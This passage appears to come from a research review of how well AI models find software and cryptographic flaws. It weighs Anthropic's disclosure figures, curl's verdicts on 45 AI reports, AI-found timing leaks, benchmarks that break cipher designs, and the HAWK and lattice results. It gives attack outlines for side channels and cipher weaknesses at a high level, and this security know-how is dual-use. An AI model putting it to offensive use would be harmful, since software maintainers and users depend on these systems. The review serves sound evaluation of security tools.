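The figures of 217 and 629 fixes come from different parts of Anthropic's site. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's full breakdown of the 7,349 ledger entries:

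| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger's fixed and reported entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 findings that the dashboard counts as reported, so the two sources seem to cover the same findings. If so, about 400 of the findings that the ledger lists only as reported must already have a patch.

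The likely reason is that Anthropic marks a finding as fixed in the ledger only when it publishes the details, normally about 45 days after the patch. This delay can't explain the whole gap, though. According to Garrity, the dashboard already counted 421 patches by 8 September. Those should normally have appeared in the ledger by 23 October, but it still listed only 217 on 2 November. The further delay could be due to exceptions, which Anthropic's policy allows, or to its practice of updating the ledger in occasional large batches. The 629 is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, though outsiders can check only 217 of those fixes in the ledger.

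The total of 629 is only 12% of the reported findings. In May, when the total was 97, Anthropic said it was low because many reports were recent, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

VulnCheck says Anthropic has made all 7,349 entries public, but most still don't show the project or the class of bug. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that "disclosed" means Anthropic has reported a finding to the maintainers, not that it has published it.

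In the audit, VulnCheck also questions how the rate of confirmed findings could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates went from 2 in September to well over a thousand. This is possible because the firms count a duplicate as confirmed if the bug is real. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws first. However, Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate in the ledger when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If someone else had already reported the bug, the entry counts as withdrawn.

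Because of the duplicates, the number of candidates is higher than the number of different flaws. The duplicates also took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. In the November update, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings.

### The 45 reports to curl

VulnCheck's strongest evidence about precision comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project had signed up for OSS Scanner and received 45 vulnerability reports on 5 November. When VulnCheck wrote its audit, it counted 34 published reports. The maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities and rejected 19, and nine were still undecided.

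The maintainers have since given a verdict on all 45. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the result:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

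Precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities and 91% for bugs of any kind. Stenberg, who leads the project, considers the reports high in quality but thinks they present bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. About 43% of the ordinary vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described a bug that was not a vulnerability.

This result is compatible with the dashboard's 94.2% because the two figures measure different things. The dashboard's figure covers findings that outside firms reviewed, with severe ones given priority. Nobody had reviewed the curl reports before they were sent, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. The curl maintainers had also recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability. *Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that in curl's system, a verdict of "none" can mean that a bug carries some risk, but less than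 the lowest rating requires.

The curl result shows that the 94.2% can't be applied to findings that go straight to maintainers, which are now the majority. Precision might also be much lower than average for a class whose flaws are hard to judge, but neither source reports it by class.

curl's record is more complete than the dashboard in one way, because it includes the rejected reports. Since 26 October, the project has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says it made this change only because the flood of reports had brought the main maintainers to their limit. Anyone can now read the 45 reports and comment on the verdicts, so researchers could sort them by class without waiting for a disclosure window to close.

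An earlier episode is a rare record of flaws that some tools missed. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that AISLE, a security company, then ran its own AI system on the code and sent 29 reports. Six of them became CVEs, all of low severity.

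Only one of the six was a memory error, a use after free. Most of the others were logic flaws, such as ways to bypass rules on which certificates to trust or which sites may receive a cookie. This fits the idea that models are more likely to miss logic flaws, but six flaws in one heavily tested program are weak evidence. AISLE sells its system and published the comparison itself, and nobody controlled how long each tool searched. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that AISLE was having similar success in Linux, but he gave no figures and didn't say which classes of flaw it found.

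Anthropic's scanner found the five confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in November, less than three months after Mythos reported in August that there was nothing more to find. Some may be in code added since then, and Anthropic may have used a different model or searched longer. If any of the five were already in curl in August, the earlier search missed them.

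## Timing leaks and other errors in cryptographic code

Cryptographic code can fail by giving a wrong answer, such as accepting a forged signature, or by giving the right answer in a time that depends on the secret key. A single well-chosen input can expose a wrong answer, but a timing leak is much harder to confirm.

### Wrong answers in wolfSSL and Botan

Anthropic's dashboard lists 13 CVEs in wolfSSL, a C library for encrypted connections. Six are labeled as memory errors, and the other seven are errors in the cryptography itself. In the other C, C++ and Rust programs on the list, 59 of 67 CVEs (88%) are memory errors, so the share of memory errors depends on what a program does as well as its language.

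Several of the seven are missing or incomplete checks. Modern encryption usually adds a tag to each message, a short code that depends on both the message and the key. The recipient recomputes the tag and rejects the message as altered if the two differ. One wolfSSL function decrypted messages without comparing the tags, and another accepted shortened tags, which are easier to guess. In a third flaw, one encryption mode repeated nonces, numbers that a sender must use only once with a given key. Repeating them can expose the contents of messages and help an attacker forge new ones.

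The most serious of the seven concerned certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity. A signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate. wolfSSL did not check the digest's size and so accepted digests that were too short for the type of key, according to *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. A shorter digest gives less protection because more certificates share it. INCIBE rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5194* lists versions 3.12.0 to 5.9.0 as affected and 5.9.1 as fixed.

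The Botan library had a similar problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a function that compared a certificate with those in the trusted store only by name and, if there was one, key identifier. The function's name suggested that it recognised known certificates, but a different certificate with matching details could pass as a trusted one. Botan 3.11.1 fixes the flaw, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-34580*.

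These flaws resemble the faulty permission check in Sun and Meng's record-management package, a kind of error that models usually missed in tests. Models may have done better on cryptographic code because published standards state rules that apply to every library.

### CryptoScope

*CRYPTOSCOPE* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a review system built around this idea. A model first summarises the code and its mathematics. If the code implements one of 42 common algorithms, the model compares it with a reference description based on US government standards. Otherwise, it checks the code for typical mistakes, using examples as a guide. The system then searches more than 12,000 short texts, from research abstracts to forum answers, for passages about similar code or mistakes, and the model uses these in its final analysis. The system does not run the code, but it can send an elliptic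 curve's parameters to a mathematics program to check whether the curve is weak.

The researchers tested the system on 92 flawed pieces of code in 11 programming languages. About 57% came from CVEs and 30% from hacking competitions, and the researchers wrote the rest. The main score, out of 100, rates how relevant, informative and logical each explanation was. The table shows this score for two of the six models, with and without parts of the system.

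| Model | Model alone | Full system | Without the first analysis | Without the stored texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 | 90.1 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 53.9 | 69.4 | 65.3 | 56.2 |

The weaker model, GLM-4-Flash, lost nearly all its gain without the stored texts, so it probably lacked the knowledge they supplied. DeepSeek-V3 depended more on the step-by-step analysis.

Explanations from the full system with DeepSeek-V3 matched the reference answer 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the model alone, as judged by a language model. The score is a separate measure, and a score of 90 does not mean that the system found 90% of the flaws. Since every sample contained a flaw, the test also couldn't measure false alarms. The stored texts include 298 write-ups of competition challenges, and the paper does not mention checking whether any covered challenges in the benchmark.

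Li, Ji and colleagues also ran the system on 20 open-source projects and listed nine flaws. Seven are well-known bad practices, such as outdated padding or too few rounds of password hashing. Two of the seven are cases of modulo bias. For example, if a program picks a digit by dividing a random number from 0 to 255 by 10 and keeping the remainder, the digits 0 to 5 each come up 26 times in 256 and the digits 6 to 9 each come up 25 times.

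The other two were a wrong method for calculating square roots and a failure to check the range of the numbers in a signature. The missing check let forged signatures pass. The same kind of omission caused a critical flaw in Java in 2022 and one of the seven wolfSSL flaws. The paper doesn't give the number of false reports or the maintainers' verdicts, so the nine flaws show that the system can find such errors but not how often its reports are correct.

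There is less evidence on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. A missing condition in the code can let a false statement pass. In a pilot described in Provable's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026), a company that builds such systems tested several tools on 67 code changes that had each introduced a bug. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 31% of the bugs (95% interval 22% to 43%) and GitHub Copilot identified 23%.

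Claude Opus also judged the answers, and Provable considers 67 cases too few. The code includes a compiler and a virtual machine, so many of the bugs may be unrelated to proofs. There is no separate figure for bugs that let a false proof pass. The pilot therefore provides weak evidence about code review in general and almost no evidence about proof errors.

### Why clean source code can still leak

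The usual defence against timing leaks is constant-time code, in which no branch and no memory address depends on a secret. A constant-time keypad would compare every digit, even after a mismatch. But code that is constant-time as written may no longer be so after a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Njungle, Kayang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DALC-CT* that one common compiler framework has over a hundred optimisation settings, and that different combinations change the compiled code in different ways.

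An exam-style question in *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, shows how small the cause of a timing leak can be. A program looks for duplicates in a secret list and joins two comparisons with "and". In C, the program skips the second comparison if the first one fails, so its running time can depend on the secret list. The benchmark's answer is that the code leaks. A sample analysis of the question assumes that both comparisons always run, so it misses the cause. However, a compiler may well translate this line into instructions that do run both, which would remove this particular leak, so you have to check the compiled program to know whether the leak exists.

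The processor can also cause timing leaks. Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, note that on many processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The KyberSlash attack exploited this in widely used post-quantum code, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Some processors also slow down to avoid overheating, and their temperature depends partly on the data they process.

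### What automatic checkers do

Adjonyo and colleagues applied four checkers to 302 versions of 15 schemes that are candidates for a US post-quantum signature standard. None of the checkers uses a language model, so the study gives a baseline for what older tools can do.

TIMECOP marks the private key as uninitialized memory, then runs the program under a tool that warns whenever a branch or memory address depends on such memory. It checks only the code that runs. BINSEC/REL2 uses symbolic execution to check whether two different keys could lead to different branches or addresses. It can produce an example of a leak, but it ran out of time or memory on every version, so the absence of a reported leak is little evidence that a version has none.

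The other two tools, dudect and RTLF, are statistical. The researchers timed about 210,000 signatures for each test, sorted the keys into two groups by the value of one bit, and checked whether the timings differed between the groups. Such tests can detect leaks that come from the processor itself, but they can't locate the cause in the code.

The table adds up the results of the first two tools across all the schemes. The researchers checked only some of the places by hand before reporting the most critical issues.

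| Tool | Alerts | Places in the source code | Issues reported to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMECOP | 5,901 | 191 | 18 |
| BINSEC/REL2 | 598 | 25 | 16 |

The two tools found 26 distinct issues in total, eight of which both tools reported. In a small sample that the researchers checked by hand, 67% of TIMECOP's alerts were false and none of BINSEC/REL2's were. Many false alarms arose because private key files also contain public data, and TIMECOP treated all of it as secret.

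The developers fixed five of the 26 issues, acknowledged another ten but had not fixed them, rejected nine, and had not responded about the other two. Some developers argued that other randomness in the scheme would stop an attacker from using the leak. So even when an alert is correct, someone still has to judge whether the leak matters.

All five of the fixed leaks occurred because the program looked up a table entry at a position that depended on a secret. Reading an entry takes longer if it is not already in the processor's fast memory, and another program on the same machine can sometimes detect which entries are there. This kind of leak is visible in the source code, so a model that only reads code could find it, but reading the code can't establish that there is no leak.

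Checkers also miss some leaks. DALC-CT, for example, counts how many instructions of each of 13 types a function executes with different secrets. Reading a different entry from the same table does not change these counts, so this method would generally miss leaks like those five.

### Timing leaks found with AI

Language models might be suited to sorting thousands of alerts by whether they involve a real secret. *Constant-Time Analysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an add-on for Claude Code that compiles a program, lists the instructions whose timing can vary, and then decides which of them touch secrets. The company calls the compiling and listing mechanical and says the sorting is the real work.

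Trail of Bits' *Trophy case* credits the add-on with finding a timing leak in an implementation of ML-DSA, a US standard for post-quantum signatures. RustSec, a database of flaws in Rust packages, describes what appears to be the same leak. The signing code used a division instruction on values derived from the secret key, and an analyser detected the instruction in the compiled program. A conventional tool would also have detected the instruction, so the model probably contributed by identifying the values as secret.

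In an earlier case, Fort (2025) reports in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* that the company AISLE's system, which later found six flaws in curl, found a timing leak in August 2025 in OpenSSL, a library which handles much of the internet's encryption. The leak affected SM2, a Chinese standard for signatures and encryption, on 64-bit ARM processors. The number of steps in one calculation depended on secret data. The code had been in releases for about two years, and OpenSSL fixed it in September 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* rates the leak only moderate because an attack would need very precise measurements and a special set-up.

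A May 2026 blog post, *OpenSSL's ARM64 SM2 Path Leaks a Private-Key Timing Fingerprint*, describes a second leak in the same file. The code skips a step whenever four consecutive bits of the private key are all zero. In tests with 100 keys, each skipped step saved about 389 nanoseconds, and the correlation between the number of skipped steps and the running time was −0.98. The running time reveals only about 3 bits of information about a 256-bit key, far too little to recover it.

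The leak was already there when AISLE's system found the first one, but it does not appear in Fort's account. The system may have missed it, or AISLE may have considered it too minor to report. The skipped step is plain in the source code, and the same library avoids the problem in its code for another standard, so if the system did miss the leak, it was not because the leak was hard to see.

The leak was also harder to fix than it appeared from reading the code. The first patch removed the time difference between two test keys, but over 100 keys the correlation was still −0.97, because other functions also contained shortcuts. A model that judged the patch by reading it could easily have approved it.

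### An agent that searches for side channels

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between models and measurements more systematically. Its system, SCAgent, looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app, without special permissions, could work out what the user is doing in other apps, and does not examine cryptographic code. Apps can ask the phone for figures about its overall state, and these change slightly with the user's activity.

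Gemini 3 Pro did the parts that required reading and guessing. It explored apps to find activities that people might want to keep private, such as planning a trip, and read system documentation to suggest figures that might reveal those activities. A second instance of the model rejected suggestions that contradicted the documentation or needed permissions an ordinary app would not have.

The researchers took each suggested measurement during different activities and kept it only if it identified the activity at least twice as often as guessing would. This is a low bar, since with 100 possible apps it means being right 2% of the time. SCAgent ended up with 39 new measurements from 24 system interfaces.

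Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on recordings of the most useful measurements and tested it on new recordings. It was 98.1% accurate at identifying which of 100 apps the user had opened, and 96.7% accurate for 100 websites. The best earlier method, which relied more on manual work by researchers, scored 94.1% and 93.7%. SCAgent still scored 95.0% and 90.1% when it could not use any previously known measurement, so the model's new suggestions were useful.

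On a recent version of the phone's software, accuracy was 96.5% for websites and 82.0% for apps, though the app test used only one recording per app. The researchers reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

The results show that a model can find real side channels when measurements filter out its wrong guesses. They don't show what share of the existing side channels it finds, because measurements only test the ones it suggests. SCAgent also started with 11 channels from earlier research, so its main results don't show how many of those it would have found without help.

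A similar approach should work for cryptographic code, with a model suggesting which operations might leak and a constant-time checker or timing test confirming the leak. But the signals there are often much weaker. The 389-nanosecond timing difference in OpenSSL was large for a timing leak, and establishing it still took thousands of measurements per key.

### Nobody has measured recall on timing leaks

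*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tests whether models can decrypt text, not whether they can find timing leaks in code. The models received 501 texts, each encrypted in nine ways, and had to recover the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 98% of those in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and none of those encrypted with the modern methods AES and RSA. The AES result doesn't show a weakness, since nobody is known to be able to break AES without the key. The RSA key, however, was the four-digit number 3233, which a person can break with a calculator. The results are for models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a newer test, also covers attacks on ciphers and not timing leaks in code.

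No study published by early December 2026 appears to report what share of known timing leaks a current model finds. The published cases show that AI systems can find some, and there is no good evidence that they miss most. The sample analysis in *QuArch* is a single example, and the second OpenSSL leak may not have been a miss.

For the same reason, the absence of side channels from the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard is weak evidence. Anthropic gives priority to severe flaws, and maintainers often rate timing leaks as moderate or low. Some projects don't treat them as vulnerabilities. OpenSSL handled the second SM2 leak as an ordinary bug and assigned no CVE, because its security policy excludes side-channel attacks from the same physical machine. A model could therefore find many such leaks without any of them appearing among the dashboard's CVEs.

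Researchers could run a first test on the 15 leaks that developers acknowledged in Adjonyo and colleagues' study, since the code that contained them is public. They could give a model the source code alone, then the compiled program, then a checker's alerts, and count how many of the 15 it found each time. The leaks have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. The sample is also small, and because it came from two checkers, it leaves out any leak that both missed.

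## Errors in the design of protocols and cryptographic schemes

The developers of wolfSSL could fix its certificate flaw by adding the missing check to their code. A design error is harder to fix, because every program that follows the design has it.

SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices that competed to become a standard of NIST, the US standards agency, had such an error. SpoC normally scrambles its internal data, which include the secret key, before using them. But one version of the design omits this step when there is no message and no accompanying data, so even a program that follows the specification exactly is insecure. According to *CryptanalysisBench*, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found this error and used it to recover the whole key.

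### Design, specification and code

The benchmark contains 191 tasks, each on an encryption, signature or hashing scheme. Most of the schemes are former candidates in NIST competitions. For 142 of them, the researchers knew of no attack fast enough for the test. Five models together broke 14 of these at full strength, and the researchers traced each break to its cause.

| Where the error was | Schemes | Example |
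|---|---|---|
| The design | 2 | SpoC leaves out a scrambling step for empty messages |
| A gap in the specification | 2 | DAGS uses one hash function for three purposes and does not tell programmers to keep them separate |
| Code that contradicts the specification | 10 | The program for Twister skips parts of the message |

Counting every broken scheme as a design error would have given a total seven times too high. Gaps in a specification are borderline cases. For example, an insecure program and a more careful, secure one can both follow the DAGS specification.

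### What can confirm a design error

The most direct way to confirm a design error is with a working attack. In this benchmark, a separate program holds the secrets, and the model submits a script that must break the scheme again with newly chosen secrets. When the script only has to answer a yes-or-no question, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about 0.1% of the time. Design errors therefore have an automatic oracle when the attack is practical to run, so the oracle argument for ranking them as the hardest class to check applies mainly when it isn't.

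Ruling out those attacks requires a proof, and a proof can be wrong. KINDI's designers left a standard safeguard out of their scheme, another NIST candidate, to save time, and published a proof that it was secure without the safeguard. One step of the proof was false. Mythos 5 found an attack that exploits this mistake, which is the other design error in the table.

Tamarin is one of the best-known tools for analysing protocols, in which two or more parties exchange messages. A user describes the protocol in Tamarin's language and states a property that should hold, for example that no outsider learns the session key. Tamarin assumes an attacker who can intercept, change, construct and inject messages (*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs*, 2026). It searches all possible exchanges, with any number of sessions running at once. The search can produce either a proof that the property holds or a sequence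 of messages that breaks it (*The Secrets Must Not Flow*, 2025). Sometimes it produces neither, and the user has to work out where it got stuck.

Tamarin describes encryption with simple equations, such as that decrypting an encrypted message with the right key returns the message. It can find mistakes in how a protocol uses encryption, but a standard Tamarin model would not reveal a weakness in the encryption scheme itself, like the one in SpoC. A proof about the protocol also doesn't cover errors in the code that implements it. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* addresses this gap by proving that large programs follow the protocol model.

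### Models that write the formal description

Translating a protocol from ordinary language into Tamarin's modelling language takes considerable expertise. *MASTA* (2026) uses a group of language-model agents to turn a written description into a complete model that Tamarin can analyse. Its benchmark has 149 tasks, built from 10 protocols and altered versions of them, some with vulnerabilities.

A good translation of a protocol into Tamarin's language has to be valid and run, and its stated properties have to mean what the protocol's designers intended. Tamarin can automatically detect many failures of the first two requirements. The third is much harder to check because Tamarin analyzes only the model it receives. If an agent leaves out a check that the real protocol makes, Tamarin may find an attack that would never work in practice, and if the agent adds a check that the protocol lacks,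 Tamarin may miss a real attack. Tamarin's reasoning about the model is correct in both cases, so someone who knows the protocol still has to compare the model with the original description.

Language models have a narrower role here than in the search for coding errors, because the agents write the description and Tamarin searches for the flaw. A high score on the 149 tasks would therefore show that models can make an established method easier to use, but it would be weaker evidence that they can find a flaw by reading a protocol. Results on short descriptions also may not carry over to the standards for mobile networks or Bluetooth, which are long and have many optional features.

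*MASTA* reports that researchers have applied Tamarin, a formal analysis tool, to TLS 1.3 (which protects web traffic), contactless card payments, and the method phones use to log in to 5G networks, and have found attacks on deployed protocols.

### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented design weakness that a model has found is in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team, including some of the university's researchers, designed the scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

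HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but they had not established whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

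The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Restoring the original level of security would require keys twice as large, which would remove many of the scheme's advantages over its competitors. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time of Anthropic's demonstration as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

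One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, worked with the model. The researcher mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to track ideas and which software to use for checks. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and two of them examined the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible. The other kept going, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked. If only the first copy had run, the model might well have reported that HAWK was sound.

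HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, the withdrawal came 17 hours after publication, but the designers had known about the attack since June and had weeks to check it.

Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's work on post-quantum cryptography, said in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) that every round of evaluation so far had removed at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. So Anthropic picked a target from a group in which flaws are fairly common, although two years of review had missed this one.

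### An attack that nobody can run

Anthropic published a second result on the same day, about AES, the most widely used block cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because it builds on earlier work in which the attacker needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

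Anyone with a large server can test the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish. Nobody can run the AES attack, so people had to check it by reading the argument. The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, partly because they were not cryptographers.

The model almost didn't attempt the problem, because in its first runs it concluded that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem too soon, and later sent three more messages urging it to look for harder and more original results. If the work had stopped after the first runs, a record of it would have listed AES as a target in which the model found nothing. A model's report that it found nothing may therefore reflect how much effort it made, which may also explain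 why Mythos found nothing more in curl in August.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal research version of Claude had found. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that three of the papers support the security of lattice-based systems. The fourth describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack structured lattices, whose extra mathematical regularity makes encryption more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on such lattices. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare.

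The attack is important because its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially when the number of structured parts in the lattice stays fixed. If each part has size n, the attack takes n^O(log n) steps, which is called quasi-polynomial growth. As a rough comparison, when n rises from 256 to 1,024, 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, while n^(log₂ n) rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰.

These figures omit the enormous constants in the real formula. A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results two weeks before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, though still far too many to carry out. Both standards keep n at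 256 and reach higher security by adding more parts, so the attack's slow growth in n doesn't directly help against their stronger versions.

Experts differ more in emphasis than on the facts. In *Now It Can Be Told*, posted just before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) concludes that these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and warns that researchers very often improve bad constants. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce new mistakes. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but leaves open whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and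 combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster. The discovery reveals a weakness in a mathematical assumption, but so far nobody has shown that the designs of ML-KEM or ML-DSA fall short of their claimed security.

People had much less checking to do than for AES, because Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement at the top of a proof matches the claim in the paper. According to Martin, AI models made that comparison for the four papers. A person can repeat it far more quickly than they could check the proofs by hand.

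In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The findings are still secret, and Johnson (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses reduce their security or break them. Because both companies found weaknesses separately, a single lucky run is a less likely explanation.

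### What happens when failures count too

The results on HAWK, AES and the lattice papers are all successes that Anthropic chose to publish. They show that models can find weaknesses in designs that experts had studied for years. Like the public records of new software flaws, they can't be used to calculate a success rate, because Anthropic has not published a full list of the schemes it tried.

Some negative results are public. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any lattices, structured or unstructured. CIRG treats the theoretical results and the lack of a quantum attack as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But the strength of such evidence depends on how long the models searched, and CIRG urges AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed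 to break and how much effort they put into each.

*CryptanalysisBench* does count failures. Besides the 142 schemes described above, it includes 49 that already had a known practical attack. The table shows how many of these each model broke in at least one of two runs. The last column is calculated from the published share of breaks that exploited the design rather than a weakness in the supplied code.

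| Model | Broken, of 49 | Broken through the design |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 25 |

The best model exploited a design error in about two-thirds of these schemes. When models failed, they had usually found the right weakness but ran out of time turning it into a working attack. None of the five models broke SIKE or two other schemes. Human researchers had already published an attack that breaks SIKE completely in about an hour on a laptop, but no model reproduced it within the time limit.

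These rates probably overstate how well models would do on unfamiliar designs, because the known attacks may have been in their training data. But the researchers describe their budgets as modest, and a search as expensive as the one on HAWK might succeed more often. The five models found only two design errors in the 142 other schemes, but nobody knows how many those schemes contain, so this result can't show whether the rates are too high or too low.

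AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, provides a cleaner test because researchers published an efficient attack on it in May 2026, after the training data of all the tested models ended. The models had to recover a secret from the scheme's outputs under different public settings, and the task became harder as the number of permitted settings fell. Four of the six models succeeded at one or more difficulty levels, but none succeeded with 15 or fewer settings.

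Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both succeeded with limits of 150 and 25 settings, but failed when there was no limit. An attack that needs only 25 settings also works when more are available, so both models failed at an easier version of a problem they had solved.

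## How the missed vulnerabilities can be estimated

As with these cryptographic schemes, nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software. Suppose a model finds 50 vulnerabilities in a program. Its recall was 83% if the program had 60, but only 10% if it had 500. A search that finds more bugs may not have higher recall, because the program it searched may have had more of them.

Tests on known vulnerabilities only partly avoid this problem. They include only flaws that some person or tool has already found, so they leave out any kind of flaw that everyone misses. A model's recall is therefore probably lower on all the flaws in a real program than on a test.

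Three methods give partial information about how many vulnerabilities a search missed: repeating the search, comparing it with a different search, and proving that no flaw of a certain kind remains.

### Repeating the same scan

If repeated runs keep finding new flaws, a single run must miss some. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured this with 300 scans of ten small JavaScript web applications. The researchers all work at Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, and 50 of the scans used that scanner. The other 250 used three Claude models in five configurations, and each configuration scanned each application five times with the same prompt.

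Snyk's scanner follows fixed rules and gave the same 44 findings every time. The researchers used these as the reference list and credited a model with a finding if it reported the same type of flaw anywhere in the same application. The table gives average recall against that list for three of the five configurations.

| Type of flaw | Opus 4.6 Medium | Opus 4.7 Max | Sonnet 4.6 High |
|---|---|---|---|
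| SQL, command and code injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Password written into the code | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Missing limits on resources | 8% | 30% | 45% |
| Insecure transport | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Improper sanitisation | 0% | 0% | 20% |

The models did best where a user's input visibly reaches a dangerous operation, and worse on missing protections, such as a limit on how much memory a request can use. Sun and Meng found a similar contrast in Python code. But the list has only 44 findings across 17 types of flaw, so a score of 0% or 100% for one type may depend on a single flaw.

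Path traversal is also a data-flow flaw, but the models found only about half of the cases. In the largest application, which handles file attachments in several places, they tended to report only a few examples of a problem. Some of the missed cases may be false alarms from the scanner. In the code that Tal and colleagues print, the file name comes from a saved record, and whether an attacker can control it depends on how the application created the record.

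The models also reported 161 findings that were not on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 in all five. Findings on the list were much more stable, and 134 of 158 appeared in all five. (Both totals add up the five configurations, so a flaw that two configurations reported counts twice.)

The 80 one-off findings average 16 per round of scans, so a sixth round would probably have added nearly 16 new ones. But nobody independently checked which of the 161 findings were real, and repeating the scans can't show which are. In one application, all 25 model scans reported an SQL injection in a function that only prints the query and never sends it to a database. In another, all 25 reported an SQL injection that is probably real and that Snyk's scanner missed.

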